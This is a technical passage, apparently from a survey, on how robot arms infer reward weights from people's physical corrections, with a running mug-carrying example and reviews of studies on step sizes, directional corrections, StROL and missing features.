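Waiting for people to show their options takes too long, because someone trying to teach well rarely gives their worst demonstration. With two possible demonstrations and β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse one in 50 attempts. Jonnavittula and Losey instead have the robot generate alternatives from the person's demonstration. The robot adds small random deformations to it, and also looks for a similar motion that needs less input and for one in which the input changes less from moment to moment.

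In a test of this approach, ten students used a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-joint Franka arm through three tasks. Each task made good teaching difficult. In the coffee task, for instance, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. Using three to five demonstrations per task, the robot that considered similar and simpler alternatives estimated the reward weights more accurately than either a robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything or one that considered only random deformations. Participants also rated it higher than both (p < 0.01). Generating the alternatives requires tuning, and the right settings may differ between environments.

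A robot could build a choice set for pushes in the same way, from a lighter push, a shorter one and a slightly misdirected one. But if every alternative is weaker than the actual push, the robot can never infer that the person had pushed far enough, because a larger weight on closeness always explains the push at least as well as a smaller one. This is reasonable if the person wanted to push further but couldn't. But a person next to a compliant arm could often have pushed harder and chose not to, and the robot should learn from that too.

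### Effort and silence

Effort gives people a reason not to push harder. In the published update, the effort term cancels because it is the same for every θ. When the robot instead normalises over a choice set, effort affects the update because it differs between options. Jeon and colleagues leave effort out of their model but note that it would be easy to add.

Suppose the example push costs the person 0.05 in units of reward, and a push twice as hard costs four times as much.

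| Options | Probability of 0.24, ignoring effort | Probability of 0.24, counting effort |
|---|---|---|
| Push down, do nothing, push up | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| The same three, and push down twice as hard | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The push becomes slightly stronger evidence, because an indifferent person is now less likely to push. More importantly, including the harder push among the options no longer reverses the conclusion, so a designer who accounts for effort can be less careful about where the list of options ends. The extra path length has a similar effect. With the fixed weight of 24 used in the mug example, the penalty for that length is 0.058 for the ordinary push and four times that for the harder one.

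Doing nothing is also an option, so it is evidence too. If the person had let the arm carry on, the probability assigned to 0.24 would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.21 if the calculation ignores effort, or to 0.27 if it includes effort. That inference is reasonable if the person has watched the motion and decided to leave it alone. But a robot that repeats the calculation at every time step would put the probability below 0.05 after three steps without a push, even when it includes effort. At 100 steps a second, that takes 30 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to react.

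The absence of a push is harder to interpret than a push, because the robot has to know whether the person considered pushing at all. They may have been looking elsewhere or waiting to see how the motion turned out. Even in the shape-sorting study, where people were there to supervise the arm, they left some of its failures uncorrected.

### How far a correction should extend

Like the choice set, the grounding is an assumption. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, tested whether people's intentions match the smooth deformations that roboticists had been using. They describe the robot's plan as an estimate of the path the person wants, and the corrected waypoint as one new data point. The robot fits that point by changing its plan as little as possible under a chosen norm.

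A Gaussian kernel is an alternative to the Euclidean and velocity norms, and it spreads a correction over a distance the designer can adjust. The table shows four groundings applied to the mug, each with waypoint 2 lowered by 8 centimetres. The kernel is one waypoint wide.

| Grounding | Waypoints lowered by (cm) | Gain in closeness | Weight after the additive update | Probability of 0.24 with three options |
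|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian kernel | 4.3, 8, 4.9, 1.1, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Velocity | 4, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Acceleration | 4.7, 8, 8.5, 6.8, 3.8 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

The choice of grounding changes the additive update by a factor of four but changes the normalised probability by only 0.10. Part of this stability comes from having just two candidate weights, and the rest comes from normalising, because a wider deformation enlarges the alternatives as well as the chosen push.

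In simulation, Zhang and Dragan varied how many kinds of object an environment contained and how many there were of each, and tested 25 environments for each combination. A simulated person always corrected the waypoint furthest from the ideal path. In simple environments, spreading the correction widely led to better paths. In crowded ones, this often moved the path closer to or further from some unrelated object, so the robot learned something the person hadn't meant to teach. The velocity norm did somewhat better than the Euclidean norm overall, except in environments with both many kinds of object and a lot of clutter.

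In Zhang and Dragan's user study, people taught a JACO2 arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop. After watching the whole motion, participants named a waypoint and moved the arm to where it should have been, while the arm compensated for its own weight. They could make up to five corrections under each norm. Zhang and Dragan conclude that the velocity norm often came closer to what people intended, particularly in uncluttered scenes, and that the robot learned a more accurate cost function with it.

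This is some of the best evidence for the smooth deformations the push-learning method relies on. However, the participants placed a weightless arm after the fact instead of pushing it while it was moving, and people can position a still arm much more carefully than a moving one. The study also compared norms the researchers had chosen. Learning the norm from corrections might show that people want a wide change for height and a narrow one for avoiding a laptop.

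### Several kinds of feedback

Each kind of feedback gives a probability for the same θ, so a robot can combine them by multiplying the probabilities. Each kind keeps its own options, grounding and β. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot arm has to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. A designer's first guess at the weights leaves many of 1,371 candidate weightings possible. One improved path and one comparison then rule out so many that every remaining weighting produces correct behavior in all four environments.

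In simulated grid worlds, a robot could ask for either demonstrations or comparisons. Averaged over 50 true reward functions, demonstrations were more useful early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine adjustments. The simulation did not include corrections, but a correction seems likely to fall between the two, since it covers a small part of the motion in detail.

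Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the person's choice of feedback carries no information. But someone who switches a robot off could have pushed it instead. Jeon and colleagues tested the value of this information in a grid world with lava, where a simulated person could either correct the robot or stop it. When every possible correction still led through lava, the person stopped the robot. A robot that took the rejected corrections into account became more certain that lava was bad and performed better afterwards. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, the same reasoning made the robot perform considerably worse. A designer therefore needs some evidence that people choose deliberately between pushing and switching off before letting the robot draw conclusions from that choice.

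Mehta and Losey's reward function is an ensemble of neural networks that learns from demonstrations, corrections and rankings of whole motions, without hand-written features. The robot deforms the person's trajectory to produce nearby alternatives, then trains the networks to score the person's version higher. It can also ask the person to rank the motions whose ranking would most reduce its uncertainty. In experiments with real robot arms, this method learned tasks more accurately than the methods it was compared with, especially unexpected tasks.

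If the robot compares the pushed path with paths slightly above and below it, and gives both less reward, it learns that the person wanted the mug at exactly that height. A reward that is linear in height can't represent this, because if it favors lower paths, the slightly lower path always gets more reward. A neural network can give the pushed path more reward than both neighbors. Whether it should depends on whether the person stopped pushing because the mug was in the right place or because they had shown the robot which direction they preferred.

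### Evidence from when people step in

Two 2026 papers use recordings from the shape-sorting study and treat the timing of an intervention as a choice. At every moment, a supervisor could take hold of the arm or let it continue, so the timing of a correction also provides evidence from all the earlier moments when the supervisor let the arm continue.

In their paper on correction timing, Wang and colleagues tried to infer where the person wanted the shape to go. One model used only the time at which the person intervened. For each candidate goal on a one-centimetre grid, it estimated how likely a correction would be at that time if that were the goal. Another model used only where the person took hold of the arm and the direction in which they first moved it. A combined model multiplied the two probabilities, after raising the one from timing to the power 0.8 and the other to the power 0.2.

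For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the motion, the combined model inferred the goal more accurately than either of the others. When Wang and colleagues included the last tenth, in which most of the corrections occurred, location and direction alone were more accurate than the combination. By then, people were taking hold of the arm close to the goal. Timing also added nothing once the robot had data on where the person let go. Timing is therefore most useful to a robot that has to respond during a correction, as the arm with the mug does.

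In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald turn each correction into a set of pairwise comparisons. Some compare the person's motion with what the robot would have done next, either as a whole or at 30 matching moments. Others compare successive moments before the person stepped in, assuming that the robot's behaviour either got steadily worse or improved up to some point and then got worse. A neural network learns to assign each moment a value that agrees with these comparisons.

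| Comparisons used | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting when the person will step in (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected motion better than planned, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| Corrected motion better than planned, moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Behaviour gets steadily worse before the correction | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour improves, then gets worse | 0.24 | 1.11 |

*Averages over 30 runs. The goal error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the inferred distribution of goals matches the target exactly.*

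Comparing the two motions moment by moment worked best for finding the goal, and assuming a steady decline worked best for predicting the next correction. A model that used both did well on both tasks, but it wasn't significantly better on either than the best single set of comparisons. Results were mostly similar for people whose corrections weren't in the training data. Replacing the neural network with a weighted sum of features raised the goal error to between 1.6 and 2.6 for the four kinds of comparison. Those features describe how the arm is moving relative to a goal, so a weighted sum might not do as badly for height or tilt.

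The training procedure also adjusts the network so that the comparisons point to the true goal. An assumption about how people judge a robot could therefore be false and still score well in the results table if it helps to separate one goal from another. The steady-decline assumption can fail in the mug example, where the original plan moves the mug closer to the table at every waypoint. If someone pushes at waypoint 2, the assumption implies that waypoint 2 was worse than waypoint 1. A robot with only the closeness feature would then infer that the person dislikes having the mug near the table, even though the push is evidence of the opposite.

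Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot, and the study of correction timing did not use its models to control one either. It is still unknown how many pushes this extra evidence would save.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person can also change the scene instead of the robot's motion. Ngui and colleagues replay a fixed motion while the person rearranges the objects around it until the motion becomes acceptable. The person is choosing among arrangements of objects, and the grounding pairs each arrangement with the same robot path. Path length, posture and speed are identical for every option, so none of them can explain the choice.

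Moving an object instead of the arm removes some of the ambiguity in a push. If a cup stands beside a laptop, dragging the arm away from the laptop also takes it away from the cup. Moving the laptop changes the arm's distance from the laptop but not from the cup. Ngui and colleagues tested this in simulation, with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup that it could ignore. When their models were trained on movements of the robot, they all learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had been, and none learned that the laptop was what mattered. When the models were trained on movements of the laptop, one that calculates each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned a preference close to the correct one. Two models based on graphs of the scene learned to avoid too wide an area.

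In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not when carrying a closed one. The researchers moved the robot but not the scene, and added examples with a closed cup to show that there was no preference in that case. The graph models came close to ignoring the laptop when the cup was closed, which a model without information about the cup could not do.

The evidence for scene edits is preliminary. Ngui and colleagues created all the examples themselves and repeated each test with five random seeds, but did not study how other people would edit a scene. In their extended-reality system, a person works with a virtual robot and virtual objects, so the system can't yet correct an arm that is already carrying a mug. Some preferences are also awkward to express through scene edits. For example, someone would have to raise the table to show that the mug is too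 high.

A planned user study will examine how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. In the framework of Jeon and colleagues, that choice would also be evidence about the person's reward function, since someone who moves the laptop and leaves the arm alone probably doesn't object to how the arm is moving.

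## Do repeated corrections lead to the right weights?

One push gives the robot rough evidence, but the person can push again. Repeated pushes might lead the robot, quickly or slowly, to the person's actual weights, θ*, or only to the path those weights would produce. The person beside the arm mostly cares about the path and how often they have to push. The weights matter when the robot moves on to another task, because wrong weights that gave a good path in one place may give a bad one elsewhere.

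### What corrections can reveal

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of paths, so the overall scale can't be inferred from the best path. In the mug example, weights of 24 on path length and 0.24 on closeness to the table give the same best path as weights of 100 and 1. Fixing the weight on path length at 24 sets the scale by convention. Scale does matter in a probabilistic model of pushing, because larger weights make better options more probable, but a larger rationality coefficient β has exactly the same effect.

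Corrections also can't separate features that always change together. The update adds multiples of ΔΦ to the starting weights, so the estimate can move only in directions where corrections have changed the feature counts. Suppose the robot has a second feature, the mug's distance from a lamp hanging above the path, and lowering the mug raises both counts equally. The best path then depends only on the sum of the two weights. If the person's weights are 0.24 for the table and 0 for the lamp, the robot can end up with 0.12 for each. This produces the right path, so the person has no reason to push again. If someone later stands the lamp on the table, the arm will swing around it, even though the person doesn't care how close the mug gets to the lamp.

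More pushes of the same kind won't fix this. The features have to vary separately, which requires a different scene or a different kind of correction. Ngui and colleagues, who have people move objects instead of the robot's arm, suggest an edit that stops exactly where the robot's motion becomes acceptable. That boundary would show how much a preference matters relative to the cost of moving, which would help determine the ratio between weights. They leave recovering weights this way to future work.

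### How far to move after each push

Even with a single weight to learn, the step size α can prevent the estimate from settling. Suppose the person knows where they want the mug and always pushes waypoint 2 exactly to that height. The best path under a weight θ lowers waypoint 2 by θ/3 metres, so the person pushes it down by (θ* − θ̂)/3. The deformation lowers the five free waypoints by three times that distance in total, and each metre adds 2 to closeness. The feature difference is therefore

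ΔΦ = 2 × 3 × (θ* − θ̂)/3 = 2(θ* − θ̂)

The update multiplies the error by (1 − 2α). The table shows how the estimate changes, starting from 0, when the person's weight is 0.24.

| Step size α | Error multiplied by | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
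| 1 | −1 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 1.25 | −1.5 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 1.05 | −0.98 |

At 0.5, one correction is enough. Above 0.5 the estimate overshoots and the person has to push the mug back up, and above 1 each correction makes the error larger. (The last row ignores the table surface, which would stop the mug.)

A designer can't always use a step size of 0.5, because the factor of 2 depends on where the person pushes and on the other weights. The factor is 1.25 at waypoint 1 and 2.25 at waypoint 3, so the best step sizes there are 0.8 and 0.44. Halving the fixed weight on path length doubles the factor to 4, and a step size of 0.5 then makes the estimate alternate between 0 and 0.48 forever. A redundant feature can also destabilise learning that had been working well. Adding the lamp feature has the same effect as halving the path-length weight, because the weights on both redundant features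 rise after each push and their sum moves twice as far.

A small α is safer and averages out errors in the person's pushes, but the person has to push more often. If their hand typically misses the height they want by 2 centimetres and they keep correcting, the estimate fluctuates by about 0.06 around the true weight when α is 0.5. When α is 0.1, it fluctuates by only 0.02, but removing 90% of the original error takes 11 corrections.

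### A guarantee about regret

The preference perceptron uses the same update with α = 1 and every weight starting at zero, and its guarantee requires no such tuning. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved the guarantee for regret, which is the true reward of the best path minus that of the path the robot proposed, averaged over T rounds. They assume that each correction recovers at least a fraction κ of the missing reward (they call this fraction α), but the update doesn't use κ. In the mug example, closing the gap recovers 43% of the missing reward at waypoint 1, 69% at waypoint 2 and 77% at waypoint 3.

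The proof begins by showing that the weights can't grow quickly. One correction changes their squared length to

‖θ̂ + ΔΦ‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + 2θ̂·ΔΦ + ‖ΔΦ‖²

The planner chose ξ_R because no other path scores higher under θ̂, so θ̂·ΔΦ is never positive. If every path's vector of feature counts has length at most R, the last term, ‖ΔΦ‖², is at most 4R². The length of θ̂ after T corrections is therefore at most 2R√T.

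Every correction that improves the true reward also moves θ̂ in the direction of θ*. Since θ̂ is the sum of all the feature differences,

θ*·θ̂ = Σ θ*·ΔΦ

and the right-hand side is the total improvement in true reward from all the corrections. The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the total improvement is at most 2R‖θ*‖√T. Each correction recovers at least a fraction κ of the missing reward, so the total regret is at most 1/κ times as large. Dividing by T gives the bound:

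average regret ≤ 2R‖θ*‖ / (κ√T)

If some corrections recover less than a fraction κ of the missing reward, the bound grows by their average shortfall divided by κ. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that if corrections achieve the required improvement only on average over what the person might do, the bound applies to expected regret.

No learning rule can beat the 1/√T rate in every case. In one counterexample, each round has its own feature, so nothing the system learns in one round helps in the next. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* gives the same worst case.

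The guarantee is too weak to be much use within one task. No two paths can differ in true reward by more than 2R‖θ*‖, so the bound limits average regret to 1/(κ√T) of that maximum. With κ = 0.69, the limit is 46% after ten corrections and takes more than 200 to fall below 10%. Actual learning can be much faster, as the mug example shows. The bound also covers only the path's reward, so it doesn't guarantee correct weights. In the lamp example, regret falls to zero while both weights are wrong.

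### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to an arm

At a step size of 1, the mug's weight alternates between 0 and 0.48 forever, and the regret never falls. Yet the planner is perfect and every correction recovers 69% of the missing reward. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the weight on path length is fixed. In the perceptron, all the weights can grow, so each new correction changes their direction less and less. An arm with a fixed weight and a constant α has no such brake. Applying the same argument to the distance between θ̂ and θ* gives a different bound:

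average regret ≤ ‖θ̂⁰ − θ*‖² / (2ακT) + 2αR²/κ

The first term shrinks as corrections accumulate, but the second stays the same. A designer can remove the second term by reducing the step size over time, as Shivaswamy and Joachims do in their algorithm for general convex losses, where the step at round t is 1/√t.

The proof can also fail because of the planner. If the planner is stuck on the wrong side of a vase, the person's path may score higher even under the robot's own weights, which makes θ̂·ΔΦ positive. If the difference in score grows with the weights, the length of the weight vector can grow in proportion to T instead of √T, and the bound on average regret no longer falls. A slow planner does less harm. If the perceptron changes its proposals only after every k corrections, the bound grows by a factor of √k, which is nearly four when 15 updates share one plan.

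Losey and colleagues assume that the intended trajectory improves on the plan, but this assumption gets harder to satisfy as the robot learns. If the mug's path is 8 centimetres too high at waypoint 2, any downward push of less than 16 centimetres improves it, but if the path is only 1 centimetre too high, a push of more than 2 centimetres makes it worse. Not pushing also adds to the bound, because a person who lets an imperfect path go ahead recovers none of the missing reward.

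The biggest obstacle is time, because a person can make only a handful of deliberate corrections during a 15-second motion. The loop may record hundreds of force samples, but these don't count as hundreds of rounds.

### Using only the direction of a push

In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues avoid overshooting by ignoring how hard the person pushes. They assume only that changing the motion in the direction of the push would improve it, if the change were small enough. Half of all possible directions meet this condition, however close the robot is to the right path.

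Each push rules out part of the space of possible weights. The slope of the true cost along the robot's current motion is a linear function of θ*. Requiring the push to point downhill therefore gives a linear inequality,

h·θ* + b < 0

where the robot can compute h and b from its motion and the push. The boundary of this inequality always passes through the robot's current estimate, because the current motion is already optimal for that estimate and its slope there is zero. The robot discards everything on the wrong side of the boundary. It then fits the largest possible ellipsoid inside the remaining region and takes the centre as its next estimate. With r weights, where r is at least 2, every cut removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, wherever the person pushes. For a simulated two-joint arm with five weights, this meant at most 83 corrections to reach the chosen precision.

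Jin and colleagues describe this as convergence to the true weights, but a region can lose its volume without shrinking to a point. In the lamp example, every cut runs in the same direction because the two features always change together. The region becomes a thin strip containing every pair of weights with the right sum, including many with the wrong value for the lamp. The scale of the weights also remains unknown unless part of the cost is fixed. Jin and colleagues fix the cost of ending away from the goal, much as the mug example fixes the weight on path length.

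Because the method discards the size of a push, the robot can overcorrect when it is nearly right. With one weight between 0 and 1, the natural version of the method halves the interval with each correction. If the person wants 0.24 and the robot starts at 0.5, an upward push moves the estimate to 0.25. The mug is now a third of a centimetre too low at waypoint 2. If the person nudges it up even slightly, the next estimate is 0.125, which puts the mug almost 4 centimetres too high. A nudge in the wrong direction is worse, because it permanently removes the true weight from the interval. Jin and colleagues allow for mistakes by averaging several corrections before making a cut.

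#### Simulated and real corrections

Jin and colleagues compared their directional method with the additive update on a simulated pendulum with four weights. They tested three correction sizes, keeping the size constant in each test, and tuned the additive update's step size for best performance. With corrections of 0.001, the additive update's path and cost converged to the right values, but its weights did not. With corrections of 0.00125, it learned faster, but the path error and regret jumped after about 30 corrections. Corrections of 0.0008 avoided the jump but made learning slow. The directional method found the true weights at every size.

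This comparison puts the additive update at a disadvantage, since a person would normally push less as the robot got closer to what they wanted. The directions of the simulated corrections also always satisfied the directional method's assumption. The result is still useful evidence that a robot can learn the right path from the wrong weights.

In the user study, 17 volunteers from an engineering college used a keyboard to play two computer games, one in which they taught a simulated arm to reach around an obstacle and one in which they taught a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate. Each person played five rounds of each game with each method. For the additive update, holding a key longer made the correction larger.

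| | Direction only | Additive update |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds, arm | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| Successful rounds, quadrotor | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round, arm | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Corrections per successful round, quadrotor | 3.3 | 12.2 |

Judging the size of a correction by how long to hold a key is probably harder than judging it by hand, with a spring pushing back. The robots also restarted the task after each correction. Jin and colleagues describe a version that continues from the robot's current position, but they did not test it with people. A later study by Xie and colleagues, in which people taught a real arm a safety boundary by moving it, gives stronger evidence that learning from the direction of corrections works through physical contact.

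A round counted as successful if the robot's path was good, whether or not it had learned the right weights. In one example, a participant taught the arm with three key presses. Two of its five weights, those on effort and on the square of the first joint's angle, did not change from their starting values in the middle of their allowed ranges. The robot had learned enough to avoid the obstacle but nothing about whether the person cared about effort. In a separate test, a real quadrotor learned to fly through a gate after three corrections from one novice, who had practised on the game first.

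The theory also requires the person to aim for the same solution in every correction. If a person guides the mug to the left of a vase and later to the right, the cuts can contradict each other even though both routes are good.

### Training the update to tolerate mistakes

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, keep the size of each push but change how the robot responds to it. They write the update as θ̂ ← θ̂ + αg, where g is ΔΦ in the mug example. With e = θ* − θ̂ for the error, an update brings the estimate closer to the true weights exactly when

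α²‖g‖² − 2α e·g < 0

This condition comes from Lyapunov analysis, which shows that a system settles by finding a quantity that keeps falling, here the squared error ‖e‖². To reduce it, the update must point at least partly towards θ*, and α must be less than 2e·g/‖g‖². In the mug example g is 2e, so the limit is 1, as in the earlier table.

A push that fails this condition moves the weights away from what the person wants. StROL therefore adds a correction ĝ, computed by a small neural network, to the original g. The network is trained before the robot interacts with anyone. The designer supplies a prior over people's weights and a model of how they push. The training program draws weights from the prior, finds the push that would best teach those weights, and adds random errors to the push. It then adjusts the network to make the left-hand side of the condition, summed over these examples,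 as negative as possible.

The left-hand side is the squared error after the update minus the squared error before it. An unrestricted network would therefore learn to move the estimate to the average of the true weights among simulated people who push that way. This is close to Bayesian inference, which is why the method can tolerate people's mistakes. If the robot has trained on people whose weight is either 0 or 0.24, it can still learn 0.24 instead of 0.48 from someone who pushes the mug too far. But training on a sum of examples doesn't guarantee that any particular push will satisfy the condition.

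#### Where the prior helps

Mehta and colleagues tested StROL with 100 simulated people correcting a robot arm near a cup and a plate. Under the prior, people wanted the arm to reach one object and avoid the other. StROL had significantly lower regret than the ordinary additive update, the single-feature rule, and a rule that ignores any push not explained by a known feature. It kept this advantage as the pushes became noisier and more biased than in training. When the simulated people's preferences came from a different prior, StROL did no better than the other three rules.

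The results were similar in tests with 250 simulated drivers, where a robot car had to predict what the driver behind it would do. StROL estimated the weights most accurately when drivers behaved as in training. When their behavior had much more noise and bias, StROL's advantage over the additive update was no longer significant (p = 0.051).

Twelve people then corrected a seven-joint Franka arm as it carried a cup past a pitcher. They watched the ideal path for each of three tasks, then taught the task to the arm. Each task had three or four features, and the prior included the right weights for two of the tasks but not the third. Across the three tasks, StROL led to significantly less correction time and lower regret than the single-feature rule and the rule that ignores unexplained pushes. People also found the arm more intuitive to teach with StROL. With the other rules, some corrected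 the arm for a long time without getting a good path, and others gave up after a few pushes.

The study did not include the ordinary additive update that Bajcsy and colleagues introduced, so it doesn't show how much StROL would improve on it. Because the significance tests combined the three tasks, they also can't establish whether StROL still helped on the task its prior left out, which is the case that matters most for someone with unusual preferences.

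To protect such people, Mehta and colleagues keep ĝ no larger than g. But a ĝ as large as g can still cancel it completely, and then the robot learns nothing from the push. They recommend a smaller limit when the designer has no reliable prior or model of how people push. They also suggest that the robot could estimate how well a person is teaching and rely less on the network when the pushes are good. The robot would then have to avoid mistaking an unusual preference for bad teaching.

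## What happens when the person cares about something the robot has no feature for?

When the robot updates its weights, it interprets every push using the features it already has, even if the person was pushing for a different reason. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes the robot's arm away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the arm a little closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table.

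### A push away from a laptop

In the mug example, suppose a laptop lies under the path and the robot can still learn only the weight on closeness to the table. At waypoint 2, the person pushes the mug sideways to move it clear of the laptop, and their hand also presses down a little. The deformation moves the five free waypoints sideways by 4, 8, 6, 4 and 2 centimetres, and down by half as much.

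The person meant to push the robot sideways, but the sideways movement affects only the path length, whose weight stays fixed. The accidental lowering totals 12 centimetres and raises the closeness count by 0.24. With α = 0.5, the weight on closeness goes from 0 to 0.12. Nothing in the robot's reward favours a path beside the laptop, so the new plan goes over it again, lower than before, and the person has to push again at the next waypoint. The table shows the effect of three such pushes with the same force.

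| Push at | Weight on closeness afterwards | Sideways shift planned at the next waypoint (cm) | Lowering planned at the next waypoint (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Waypoint 3 | 0.26 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Waypoint 4 | 0.38 | 0 | 7.8 |

After three pushes, the plan still passes over the laptop, and at waypoint 5 the mug is almost 8 centimetres lower than it would have been without them. If the person also pushes the mug back up, the weight falls until the next sideways push raises it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* describes a similar case where a person tried to keep a cup upright but the arm had a feature only for distance to the table. The arm learned weights unrelated to the cup's angle, and its path oscillated.

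### Judging a push by its wasted effort

The push away from the laptop is an inefficient way to lower the mug, since pushing straight down would have lowered it just as much with less effort. Bobu and colleagues use this inefficiency to estimate the rationality coefficient β for each push, instead of fixing it in advance. A low estimate suggests that the person wanted something the robot has no feature for.

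Ideally, the robot would maintain a joint belief about β and the weights, but that takes too long during a push. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first. They assume that the person decides what feature counts the path should have, then looks for an easy push that produces them. If u_H* is the smallest push that would produce the same counts, a Laplace approximation gives the probability of the actual push:

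P(u_H | β) ∝ β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u_H*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the effort penalty. Wasted effort makes a large β less probable, while the factor β^(k/2) makes it more probable. The two balance at the most likely value:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u_H*‖²))

For the mug, let k = 2 (down and sideways) and λ = 1. One unit of force is the downward part of the laptop push. The person pushed 1 unit down and 2 sideways, so ‖u_H‖² is 5. A push of 1 unit straight down would have changed the closeness count by the same amount, so ‖u_H*‖² is 1. The table compares the laptop push with two others.

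| Push | Down | Sideways | Wasted effort, ‖u_H‖² − ‖u_H*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the laptop | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Nearly straight down | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Away from the laptop, a quarter as hard | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |

The last row shows a weakness of the formula, which measures the amount of wasted effort rather than the proportion. A gentle push away from the laptop therefore looks as well explained as a firm push that is almost straight down. The gentle push changes the weights less, but it is no more trustworthy than the harder push in the same direction.

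#### From confidence to learning

The value of β̂ means little by itself because it depends on λ and on the units of force. To calibrate it, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes for which they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. They fitted one distribution of β̂ to the pushes the robot's features could explain (E = 1) and another to the rest (E = 0). For a new β̂, they use these distributions and Bayes' rule to compute p, the probability that E = 1. They do this separately for each feature because people often change several features at once by accident.

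If the features can explain the push, the robot uses the same likelihood as before. If they can't, it treats the change in feature counts as random noise that contains no information about the weights. The update becomes

θ̂′ = θ̂ + αwΔΦ

where

w = p e^(θ̂′·ΔΦ) / [p e^(θ̂′·ΔΦ) + (1 − p)(ν/π)^(n/2) e^(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)]

Here n is the number of features, and ν sets how tightly the noise clusters around zero. (The original papers minimise a cost, so their signs are reversed.) The new weights appear on both sides of the equation, so the robot solves it numerically. The fraction w lies between 0 and 1, and setting p = 1 gives the ordinary update.

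In the mug example, suppose p is 0.1 for the first laptop push and ν is 10. Then w is also about 0.1, and the weight on closeness rises to 0.012 instead of 0.12. For the straight-down push in the original example, p is 0.9, so w is 0.98 and the weight still reaches 0.24. The designer has to choose ν with care because a very small or very large value makes the noise explanation so improbable that w approaches 1 and the robot learns from every push.

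### Tests on a robot arm

Twelve people supplied the calibration data by pushing a JACO arm that did not learn. On each run, they pushed once to change the cup's height, angle or distance from their body. Bobu and colleagues then calculated β̂ as if the robot had different sets of features. β̂ was significantly higher when the relevant feature was included (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), though, as in the first JACO2 study, the degrees of freedom suggest that the p-value is too small. The unexplained pushes also noticeably changed the known features, and these accidental changes mislead the ordinary update.

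Another twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, then corrected the arm while it learned. In two of the four tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants used both the ordinary update and the confidence-weighted one without knowing how either worked.

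| Confidence-weighted update compared with the ordinary one | Feature present | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, measured in feature counts | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
| Total distance the weights moved | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the confidence-weighted update. The papers give F(1,7) = 9.15 and p = 0.0046 for this result, but that F value with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.02. Participants did not think the arm understood them or did the task any better, which is expected because a robot without the right feature can't learn what they want under either update.

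The calibration data came from pushes on the same type of arm and included corrections to the same two properties of the cup. A designer who doesn't know which features are missing would have to hope that future unexplained pushes resemble the recorded ones. Bobu and colleagues say in the longer paper that they cannot yet automate the calibration.

In the longer paper, the loop would ideally have run at 60 hertz, but replanning was too slow, so after registering a push the arm ignored further force until it finished the update. This also limited how many times it could count a single push as new evidence.

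### When effort gives the wrong answer

The robot's confidence can be low even when no feature is missing. Someone who wants the mug lower might push at the same slant as the person avoiding the laptop, because they are standing in an awkward place or have a weak grip. The robot would compute the same β̂ and ignore most of the correction. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a poor model of how people push.

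The robot can also be highly confident that its features explain a correction when they don't. If someone pushes the mug straight down to keep it clear of a hanging plant, the push is also an efficient way to bring the mug closer to the table, so the robot would learn the full weight on closeness to the table even though the person cares only about the plant.

This happened when Bobu and colleagues applied the same idea to demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some demonstrations also happened to avoid a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From one of these alone, the robot was highly confident that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. It was less confident when it considered all twelve demonstrations together, because others ignored the laptop.

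More features can make a missing one harder to detect. If the robot in the mug example also had a feature for distance from the left-hand wall, it might interpret a sideways push away from the laptop as an efficient request to move towards or away from that wall. Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with many features will need varied input before it can tell that none of its explanations fits.

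A robot with low confidence could ask the person what they meant or ignore the push. Ignoring the push keeps the mug from sinking towards the laptop, but the robot needs a new feature to move the mug aside.

### Tracing the missing feature

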